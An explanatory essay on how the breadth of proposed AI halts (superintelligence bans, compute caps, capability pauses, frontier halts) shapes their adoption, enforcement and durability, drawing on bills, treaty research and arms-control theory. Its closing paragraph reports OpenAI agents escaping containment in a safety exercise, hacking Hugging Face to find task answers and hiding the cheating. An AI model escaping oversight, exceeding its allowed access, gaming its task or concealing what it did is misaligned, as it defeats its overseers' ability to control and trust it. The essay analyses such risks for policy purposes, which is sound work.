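# How the breadth of a proposed AI halt changes its political feasibility

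## What would each proposed halt forbid?

A halt on artificial intelligence is a law, or an agreement between governments, that forbids some part of making AI systems more capable. Many supporters fear that companies will build systems nobody can control, while others worry more about jobs, weapons or the concentration of power. Their proposals differ in what they would forbid. Some would outlaw only superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Others would cap the computing power used to train a model, or bar companies from building models beyond a set level of ability. The most sweeping would end all frontier development, the work of building models more capable than the best that exist.

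The breadth of a halt is how much AI activity it forbids. Judging whether a broader halt removes more danger and is harder to pass requires knowing what each halt would make illegal. That depends on how developers build a model, because each halt applies to a different stage of development.

### How developers build a frontier model

A modern AI system is a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of numbers called "weights". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, describes how a network is trained in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A computer runs the network on an example, scores the result, adjusts the weights to improve the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. A network learning to recognize images assigns a probability to each possible label, and each adjustment raises the probability of the right one.

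A frontier AI project needs thousands of specialized chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers and sit together in data centers. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

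In the next stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a large fraction of all good-quality writing, and often learns to predict images and sound too. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In early 2025, Aguirre estimated that training leading models took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP (10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros). If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without rest, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

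A pretrained network predicts text well but is not yet a very useful assistant. In post-training, developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the network for answers that people prefer and for tasks it completes correctly. They also train it to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. These later stages can improve performance a great deal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56%, while its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%.

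Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also uses computing power, and a reasoning model given more of it can work longer on a problem. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI. At that rate, 2,000 to 20,000 puzzles would take as much computation as training GPT-4, which he puts at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can raise performance further by giving a model tools, such as web search, or by having several copies check one another's work.

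AI progress depends on research as well as chips. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations.

A law could apply at any of these points, or earlier. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders, would stop the construction of new data centers, but companies could keep training models in existing ones.

### The four halts

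**A ban on superintelligence only** would make it illegal to build or deploy a system whose abilities pass a very high threshold. Everything below the threshold would stay legal, at any scale of training. The best-known example is the Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025, which defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The threshold is so high that the ban might not require any company to change anything on the day it took effect. It would later constrain the few laboratories close to the threshold, which would have trouble telling when they were about to cross it. Scher and colleagues point out that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities.

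**A compute cap** is a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, and sometimes also on the power used to run one. Aguirre proposes such a cap, and the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human give example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. The second limit is generous, since it equals the computing power needed to run about thirty thousand copies of the original GPT-4, each at about the speed of human thought.

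The rules for counting computation matter as much as the limits themselves. Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer who fine-tunes an existing model must add the new computation to the old total. A developer who trains a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation, must also count the large model's training. Without these rules, a company could build a strong model from many runs that each stayed under the limit. Computation used for discarded trial models does not count.

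Most of the burden would fall on the few companies that can afford the largest runs, though chipmakers and data center owners would have duties too. Developers would have to register any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and hardware in a cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. Below the cap, a developer could build anything the algorithms available at the time allowed. Aguirre acknowledges that a cap "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems," but argues that computing power is much easier to control than the abilities of complex software.

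**A capability pause** forbids developers from building models above a measured level of ability, the capability threshold, without permission. The open letter of March 2023, as quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The threshold applies equally to gains from post-training and gains from a bigger pretraining run, which is the main advantage over a compute cap. Companies could still sell weaker models, make them cheaper and adapt them to new jobs. Any laboratory whose next model might cross the threshold would have to hold back, and somebody would have to design and run the tests.

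**A frontier halt** stops all work on models more capable than today's best, whatever the method or the size of the training run. The MIRI draft comes closest, since it would restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building narrow systems such as self-driving cars. This halt affects the most people, covering laboratories, chip owners, and individual researchers. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills.

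| Halt | Object restricted | Trigger | Activity left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | The finished system | Ability far above the human level on most cognitive tasks | Every weaker model, at any scale of training |
| Compute cap | The training run, and sometimes the running of the model | A number of FLOP | Any model under the number, whatever it can do; better algorithms |
| Capability pause | The next, stronger model | A test result, or a comparison with a named model | Sale, use and adaptation of weaker models |
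| Frontier halt | All work toward stronger general-purpose models, research included | An attempt to pass the best existing models | Use of existing models; narrow tools |

### Duration, membership and strictness

People arguing about a halt's breadth often confuse it with something else, most commonly its duration. The Sanders-Casar bill, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, pairs a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI, so its narrower rule lasts longer. MIRI's researchers want a very broad halt that could last for decades. A six-month pause on all frontier work forbids more, while it lasts, than a permanent ban on superintelligence does, even though "pause" sounds milder.

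The number of countries bound is also a separate matter. One government acting alone could adopt any of the four, though it is doubtful how much that would achieve. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pact elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. Aguirre's plan starts with an American pause, which the United States could lift if other countries declined to follow.

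Strictness is how forcefully a rule restricts the conduct it covers. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop voluntarily, and asked governments to step in only if the laboratories did not. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A single proposal can also combine degrees of strictness. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted.

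### Three parts of political feasibility

One of the three questions about a halt's political feasibility is whether it would be adopted, meaning passed into law or accepted in a binding agreement. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), considered the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

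Enforceability is how well governments can detect and stop violations of a halt. It depends largely on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Inspectors can count chips and read power meters, but it is harder to judge whether a model has become smarter than all humans at most tasks, and they may not be sure until it is too late.

A halt is durable if it keeps working. A later government can repeal a law, and a country can leave a treaty. A halt can also remain legally in force but become less effective through what policy researchers call leakage, which is progress by routes the halt leaves open. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to cut the minimum size of the clusters they monitor to a third each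 year to keep the same assurance about what people could build. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate, which would keep the rule effective but require governments to agree on it repeatedly.

These three need not change together. For example, a government might readily sign a ban on something no company sells but have no way to tell whether anyone had broken it.

### The position of the line

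The table lists the four halts roughly from narrow to broad, but the order is not a strict ranking. The superintelligence ban and the capability pause are both triggered by a level of ability, and differ mainly in how high that level is. The breadth of a compute cap also depends almost entirely on where the cap is set.

The compute thresholds in three current proposals differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Aguirre's example cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, while MIRI's is 10²⁴, about a twentieth of GPT-4's. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill covers systems whose training took 10²⁵ operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That includes GPT-4, a model from 2023. The bill, which has "superintelligence" in its title, would therefore both ban a technology that is far off and pause work that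 companies have been doing for years.

The highest of those caps is a thousand times the lowest. The highest would let a company train a successor to GPT-4 many times its size, while the lowest would forbid training another DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, near-frontier models of 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The lowest cap would therefore be a frontier halt for anyone using 2025 methods. Better algorithms would still allow some progress under the cap, so MIRI's proposal also limits research. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low cap by arguing that nobody knows how much computation dangerous capabilities require.

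The wording of a definition, like a numerical threshold, can determine what a halt forbids. The sponsors' first summary of the Sanders-Casar bill defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. In early 2025, Aguirre had already classed o1 and Claude 3.5 as "human-competitive," meaning that they performed tasks at the average human level and sometimes above it. Read literally, the summary may well cover models that were on sale more than a year before its release.

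The bill as introduced bans AI that exceeds human performance, and also any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to automate AI research. In a hostile opinion piece for Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen notes that the sponsors themselves said today's models can do this. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Both can be right, since a law may spare most AI and still ban the leading models.

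A halt with a fixed threshold also becomes broader as the technology advances. GPT-4 was the strongest public model when the 2023 letter appeared, so the halt proposed in the letter was, in effect, a frontier halt. A law with the same wording in late 2026 would be broader, because it would forbid companies to train new models far weaker than those their customers already use.

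## Why might a narrower halt be easier to agree but do less?

Forbidding a product that nobody sells costs a government very little. Forbidding work that large companies do every day costs a great deal, but it would also stop more of the danger. Multiplying three numbers gives a rough way to compare halts that differ in both respects:

*expected risk removed = chance of adoption × chance that governments keep the halt once they adopt it × share of the risk it removes if they keep it*

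Governments keep a halt if they stay in the agreement, obey it and make their companies obey it. Leakage, in which AI development moves outside what the halt covers, breaks no rule, but it reduces the share of risk the halt removes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects some leakage even if the cap on computing power is below what developers commonly use.

### An example with invented numbers

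The probabilities in this table are inventions. They show how the arithmetic works and are not estimates.

| Halt | Chance of adoption | Chance governments keep it | Share of risk it then removes | Expected risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Capability pause | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Compute cap | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.063 |
| Frontier halt | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.036 |

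The compute cap removes the most risk in expectation, 6.3%, although it doesn't have the highest number in any of the three columns used to calculate that result. Its estimated chance of survival is much higher than the superintelligence ban's because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's abilities.

The frontier halt comes last because its chance of adoption is only one in twenty. If governments adopted it, it would remove 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 of the risk in expectation, compared with 0.42 for the cap and 0.15 for the superintelligence ban. It would overtake the cap if its chance of adoption rose above about 0.09 (0.063 ÷ 0.72). A campaigner who thought a determined effort could raise that chance from one in twenty to one in ten would have reason to work for the frontier halt.

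The ranking depends heavily on the chance that governments keep each halt. If they always kept what they adopted, the superintelligence ban, which is the narrowest halt, would rank first at 0.15, followed by the capability pause at 0.10, the compute cap at 0.09 and the frontier halt at 0.045. Doubts about enforcement lower the ban to third place. Someone who thinks inspectors could police it as well as a compute cap would raise its chance of being kept from 0.30 to 0.70, which would give it a score of 0.105, well ahead of the others. A 0.42 chance of being kept would tie it with the cap.

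### How much a treaty asks of its members

By the 1990s, one group of political scientists had found that states usually comply with their treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish them, and concluded that enforcement matters less than most people think. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that compliance is high because most treaties require so little. They compare this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

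The depth of a treaty is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In one illustration, two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To protect a 5% cut, each country need only threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to suspend it forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

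A broader halt is usually deeper, meaning that it requires a bigger change in behavior. A superintelligence ban might pass easily because no company could break it yet, so it would require little change at first. For the same reason, good compliance in the first years would be weak evidence that the ban worked.

The comparison with tariffs fails on timing. A tariff cut requires roughly the same sacrifice every year, while a superintelligence ban requires nearly all of it at the end, when a laboratory has to give up what could be an enormously valuable product. By then, a penalty that was sufficient at signing may be far too small. Punishment also works in the tariff model because the cheater must keep trading with the countries it cheated, but a government that gained a decisive military lead from a secret superintelligence might not care about losing trade.

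A broad halt can also be shallow in practice. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that an agreement's depth has several dimensions, which depend on how negotiators design it. A frontier halt with no inspectors or penalties might change very little, even though it would forbid a great deal.

### How many countries join

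The economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would have either many members who promised little or a few who promised a lot, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. Barrett (2002) later showed that countries will often do better with the shallow treaty that everyone joins, under a somewhat weaker assumption about how rationally they behave.

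Economists call a treaty "broad" when many countries belong to it, even if it forbids little. Applied to AI, Barrett's choice is between a superintelligence ban that nearly every government signs and a frontier halt that only a few sign.

Compared with a climate treaty, an AI halt might be more easily undermined by a country that stays out, but it might also need fewer members. If ten countries cut their emissions, the atmosphere benefits even if the rest do nothing, whereas if ten countries stop frontier development, a laboratory in an eleventh might still build the system they feared. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, notes that in one standard type of climate model, at most three countries choose to join a treaty. Three countries would be far too few for the climate, but they could include most of the world's frontier developers, at least for a while.

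Harstad also explains why joining and complying are separate problems. A country decides whether to join at the start, then decides every day whether to comply. A cheater can also expect the other members to keep their promises until they notice the cheating, which can make compliance harder to secure than membership. This is a good reason to estimate the chance of adopting a halt separately from the chance of keeping it.

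Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, also uses breadth to mean the number of members, and argues that adding members need not make a treaty shallower. He argues that the trade-off arises when every member has to adopt the same policy. In his model, it disappears when members can accept different limits. In his example, four countries would each choose to emit one unit of pollution and a fifth would choose two. If all five sign, with a looser limit for the heavy polluter, they emit 2.18 units in total. If the four exclude the heavy polluter, total pollution is 3.47 units, and three of the four cut their own pollution by less than they would in the larger treaty.

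Negotiators could set a compute cap this way, giving a reluctant country a higher limit. They could not do the same with a ban on superintelligence, because a country is either allowed to build it or not. Even for a compute cap, Gilligan's solution is less attractive than it is for pollution, where a heavy polluter's partial cut still reduces the total pollution that everyone suffers from. Much of the danger from AI may come from the world's most capable system, in which case the country with the loosest limit would set the level of risk for all the others. Gilligan's work is therefore better evidence that negotiators can bring in more countries than that they can forbid more without losing support.

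Another way around the conflict is to divide up the problem. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases. The equivalent for AI might be separate but linked agreements on chips, training runs and research. A treaty on methane would still be useful if talks on carbon dioxide failed, but the inputs to AI are not independent in this way. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a durable halt would have to cover computing power, algorithms and data together, because progress in one can cancel out limits on another.

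### Inspection and state secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the inspections needed to catch cheating can also expose a country's military secrets. Governments therefore cannot solve the enforcement problem just by sending more inspectors.

In a model of arms inspections, one state might arm itself and another wants to be sure that it does not. Inspectors have to see enough to make secret arming too risky, which sets a minimum level of openness. The maximum is the level beyond which the inspecting state would rather use the information, in an attack or an arms race, than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would be better off with one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

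Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces, where a search would also have revealed how his guards protected him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

An agreement needs more monitoring when cheating would bring a large and rapid advantage. Coe and Vaynman point out that a technically skilled state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limited to zero, because a few extra bombs matter less than the first few. A superintelligence ban resembles the limit of zero, since one violation could change the balance of power. Other governments would want to watch very closely, so the narrowest halt might need the most intrusive inspections.

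States also have to be more open when the forbidden activity is small, quick or easy to confuse with a legal one. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction, but failed to agree on aircraft, which came from the same factories as civilian planes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. When the uses look alike and the technology is widely used, states need intrusive inspections but have too much to lose from them. The paper calls this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and places AI in it.

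Their forecast is about agreements that would restrict military AI but not civilian AI. None of the four halts depends on that distinction, since each would apply to both. But each would require inspectors to make some other distinction, such as telling a superintelligence from a system just short of one, or research on stronger models from work on existing ones.

The danger of exposing secrets is almost the same for AI, because a data center may hold commercial software, military work and the weights of a valuable model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful that physical access to data centers can often make up for monitoring technology that is not yet ready. Inspectors may catch violations this way, but this is also the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman expect governments to refuse. Better inspection methods can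 ease this conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets. In the 1980s, American negotiators devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the legal ones. Whether a similar device could work for AI depends on the methods available for verifying compute.

### Where the formula can mislead

Multiplying the three numbers is valid as long as each is estimated with the others in mind. Suppose negotiators add strict inspections to the superintelligence ban and double the chance that governments keep it, from 0.30 to 0.60. If the inspections also halve the likely support, the chance of adoption falls to 0.15 and the score remains 0.045. But Downs and colleagues observe that states rarely put much effort into negotiating agreements they expect others to break, so a more enforceable halt may instead be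 easier to adopt.

Whether governments would keep a halt also depends on the political conditions that led them to adopt it. Finke suggests that governments with a stronger belief in the dangers of AI would care less about protecting their sovereignty, much as fear of nuclear war led states to accept international inspectors. Governments that adopted a frontier halt would probably be very frightened of AI. An estimate based on today's politics would then understate the chance that they would keep it.

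A single probability that a halt will be kept doesn't show how long it would last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries that continue to accumulate chips. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need less than six. A country that cheats in secret therefore benefits sooner, and deterring it takes more monitoring. In the main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never viable.

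Gan's figures are illustrative, but a pause that leaves companies free to build data centers makes a future violation quicker. A broader halt that also limited the growth of computing capacity would slow such a violation, so it might last longer.

The formula also assigns zero value to a halt that collapses, when the true value could be negative. Governments might spend years negotiating and defending a weak ban while companies approached the threshold, and the public might assume that somebody had dealt with the problem. Suppose that each halt that governments adopt but fail to keep adds 0.10 of the original risk. In the example, the superintelligence ban has a 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 chance of failing this way, compared with 0.01 for the frontier halt. The ban's score would fall from 0.045 to 0.024, and the frontier halt's only from 0.036 to 0.035. The ban would rank last if each failure added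 more than 0.045 of the original risk.

A failed halt could also leave something useful behind, such as trained inspectors or a register of chips. If it slowed development before it collapsed, it would have given researchers more time to work on safety. In Gan's example, one year of such research at the normal pace reduces the danger at every later level of ability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. A capability pause that lasted a year could therefore be worth having even if it then collapsed, whereas a superintelligence ban that collapsed just as it began to restrict anyone would have given researchers no extra time.

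Even a halt that governments keep can increase risk if it binds the wrong countries. Gan finds that some domestic rules that slow the leading country make that country less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world, because a rival that is still racing can catch up when AI is already very capable.

A broad rule is sometimes easier to police than a narrow one. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors enforcing the production ban would watch a few large plants that work slowly. Under the weapons ban, they could have to visit many military bases to look for a small, quick activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman consider an even broader rule that the great powers could have tried between the wars, a ban on making any mechanized vehicle,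 civilian or military. Inspectors would not have had to distinguish tank factories from truck factories, but everyone would have had to give up trucks. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out bargains in which countries give up something useful to make cheating easier to spot.

A frontier halt is that kind of bargain. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, which avoids the need to find the exact line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions a more cautious approach, in which governments could list what developers may do and forbid everything else.

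Breadth makes a halt easier to enforce only where it removes a difficult distinction, and harder where it adds activities that are difficult to see, which can include research on algorithms. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable. The 0.80 in the table may therefore be too high for the frontier halt. If limits on research proved so hard to enforce that the figure fell to 0.40, the halt would need an adoption chance of about 0.18, twice the earlier figure, to overtake the compute cap.

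## Can a ban on superintelligence alone be defined and enforced?

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it: broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built "safely and controllably," and "strong public buy-in." Governments could lift the ban once both conditions were met, but would not have to.

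The signatories have little else in common politically. Hardin, writing for the institute, lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes another signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, as one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters.

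The statement's signatories may not agree on what it would forbid. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be beyond human understanding or control, in which case nobody could ever meet the statement's first condition. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said companies use the word to mean AI that imitates people and makes money from advertising, which sounds much like products already on sale. The public may be divided too. In a poll released with the statement, 30% wanted superhuman AI never to exist and 34% wanted proof of safety first.

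The sentence does not define superintelligence; the institute's announcement does. Neither text specifies who would judge whether scientists agree, whose public support would count, or how to measure that support. Nor does either specify what developers should do as their models approach superintelligence. These gaps matter little in a petition, but a law that sends people to prison has to be more exact.

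### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. In those three weeks the definition of superintelligence changed several times. The sponsors' summary and a press release issued the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, worded it differently, and Sanders used a third wording in a post on X.

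OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, Astra is a good test of each wording.

| Wording | Test of ability | Would GPT-6 Astra be illegal? |
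|---|---|---|
| Summary, September 3 | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or would after easy modification | Yes |
| Press release, September 3 | Surpasses human intelligence, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands | Unclear |
| Sanders on X, September 3 | Smarter than any human, and able to operate beyond human control | Probably not |
| Bill, September 23 | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks | Depends on which humans and which tasks |

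The summary would have banned AGI because it covered a system that "matches" human performance. The bill text drops that word, according to Stan, so it is arguable whether the bill would ban a model like Astra, which would clearly have been illegal under the summary.

Whether the ban would cover Astra remains arguable because "human performance" could mean the performance of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. Astra may well beat the average adult at most written tasks. If so, the first reading would ban it, but the last probably would not. The Future of Life Institute's definition settles this point by specifying all humans, but someone still has to list the tasks before anyone can say what counts as "most" of them. A model would cross the line sooner if the list were full of mathematics and programming than if it were full of negotiation and long projects.

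The bill also has a second test, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Meeting either test is enough to make a system illegal. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes an earlier Senate bill that would have set up a program to assess systems meeting three conditions at once. They would have to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and be potentially able to modify themselves to escape control. This category is much narrower because it leaves out a brilliant but obedient assistant. The drawback of using it for a ban is that prosecutors would have to show that a system could escape control, and the clearest evidence would be an actual escape.

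### The pause, the penalties and the new department

The bill would cover Astra's successors even if courts read the definition generously. The bill's temporary pause has a compute threshold that GPT-4 had already passed, so it would almost certainly cover any new frontier model. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model publicly.

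The bill therefore ties the length of the pause to hiring. A president who disliked the AI companies could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and a president friendlier to them could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules.

The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as launching unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The penalties also cover attempts to get around the rules. The "corporate death penalty" usually means forcing a company to dissolve. Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum prison sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also seek international agreements to ban superintelligence and use tools such as export controls to prevent it.

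The bill is unlikely to pass in the little time left before this Congress ends in early January 2027. It would then lapse, and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to an Associated Press report, Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, asking for "a more measured approach."

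Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The pause is the broader half of the bill, so Sanders and Casar might have met less resistance if they had offered the superintelligence ban alone.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill on September 8, 2026, to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

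ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralize, evade or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A model could surpass every living mathematician and remain legal. This definition is closer to what most supporters of a ban fear than one based on human intelligence, and it avoids the argument about which humans to use for comparison.

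A specialized hacking program that could evade the police and cripple a power grid might meet this definition, although few people would call it superintelligent. It would also be unsafe to test whether a system could defeat an army by letting it try. Sobel had used a different definition in an earlier amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering systems that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight "and upend international stability." The later bill drops the requirement about international stability, so it would cover more systems.

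The draft also makes it a crime to work intentionally toward such a system, even if no one succeeds. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code is a defense. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Malo Bourgon of MIRI said that most of the biggest AI companies are on record as trying to build superintelligence. Those statements could be used against them under such a law, though the companies would presumably reply that they intend to build a kind that obeys the authorities. The maximum sentence for individuals is life in prison, while companies would face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would have to order the model destroyed, except for anything needed as evidence.

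These offenses apply only to work done at least partly in Britain. Engineers in London who directed a training run in an American data center could be breaking the law, but a company that did all the work abroad would not be.

More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They also wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a treaty. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it did not rule out narrower measures on national security.

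Parliament scheduled the bill's next stage, the second reading, for November 13. Bills from individual members very rarely become law without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI*. The campaign continued in October, when the Plaid Cymru member Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate to call for restrictions and an international agreement, according to Mansfield's *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026). The draft may matter more as a model for other countries, since ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

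### One name for all AI

On September 22, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence would now be called "super intelligence." He said "artificial" made the technology "sound fake," Roll Call reported. A week later, he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use the new name but leaving the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

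The administration now uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI, as does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary company commitments. This should make little difference in an American court, because a statute can define its own terms, as the Sanders-Casar bill does. It could do more damage to a campaign or a negotiation, because opponents can use the administration's definition to present a narrow ban as a ban on all AI, including the chatbot on a voter's phone.

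A treaty that used the word "superintelligence" without defining it could cover either a machine nobody has built or every AI product on the market. Negotiators could avoid this problem by describing the banned system without naming it, as ControlAI's definition would allow. But Trump would still see the technology as a prize. He said in the same speech that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and it will be hard to persuade a government that believes this to ban the technology, whatever the treaty calls it.

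### Why the ban would act late

Even if a legislature settles on a definition, officials would have to apply it to something that does not yet exist. Weapons inspectors can study a banned missile that has already been built, but officials have no superintelligence on which to check a test. The British government acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence in a parliamentary answer of November 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but said that people must take the possibility seriously.

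Developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, but a test reveals only the abilities that the testers manage to bring out. The same model may do much better a few months later, when a user gives it better tools or more time to work. The phrase about easy modification in the Sanders-Casar summary seems to address this problem, but a developer cannot know in advance every modification that others will find easy.

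A model may also conceal what it is doing. In an incident that Sen. Bernie Sanders cited, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide the cheating, and Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, even though it was running the exercise itself. A government inspector who visited every few months would have much less information than OpenAI had.

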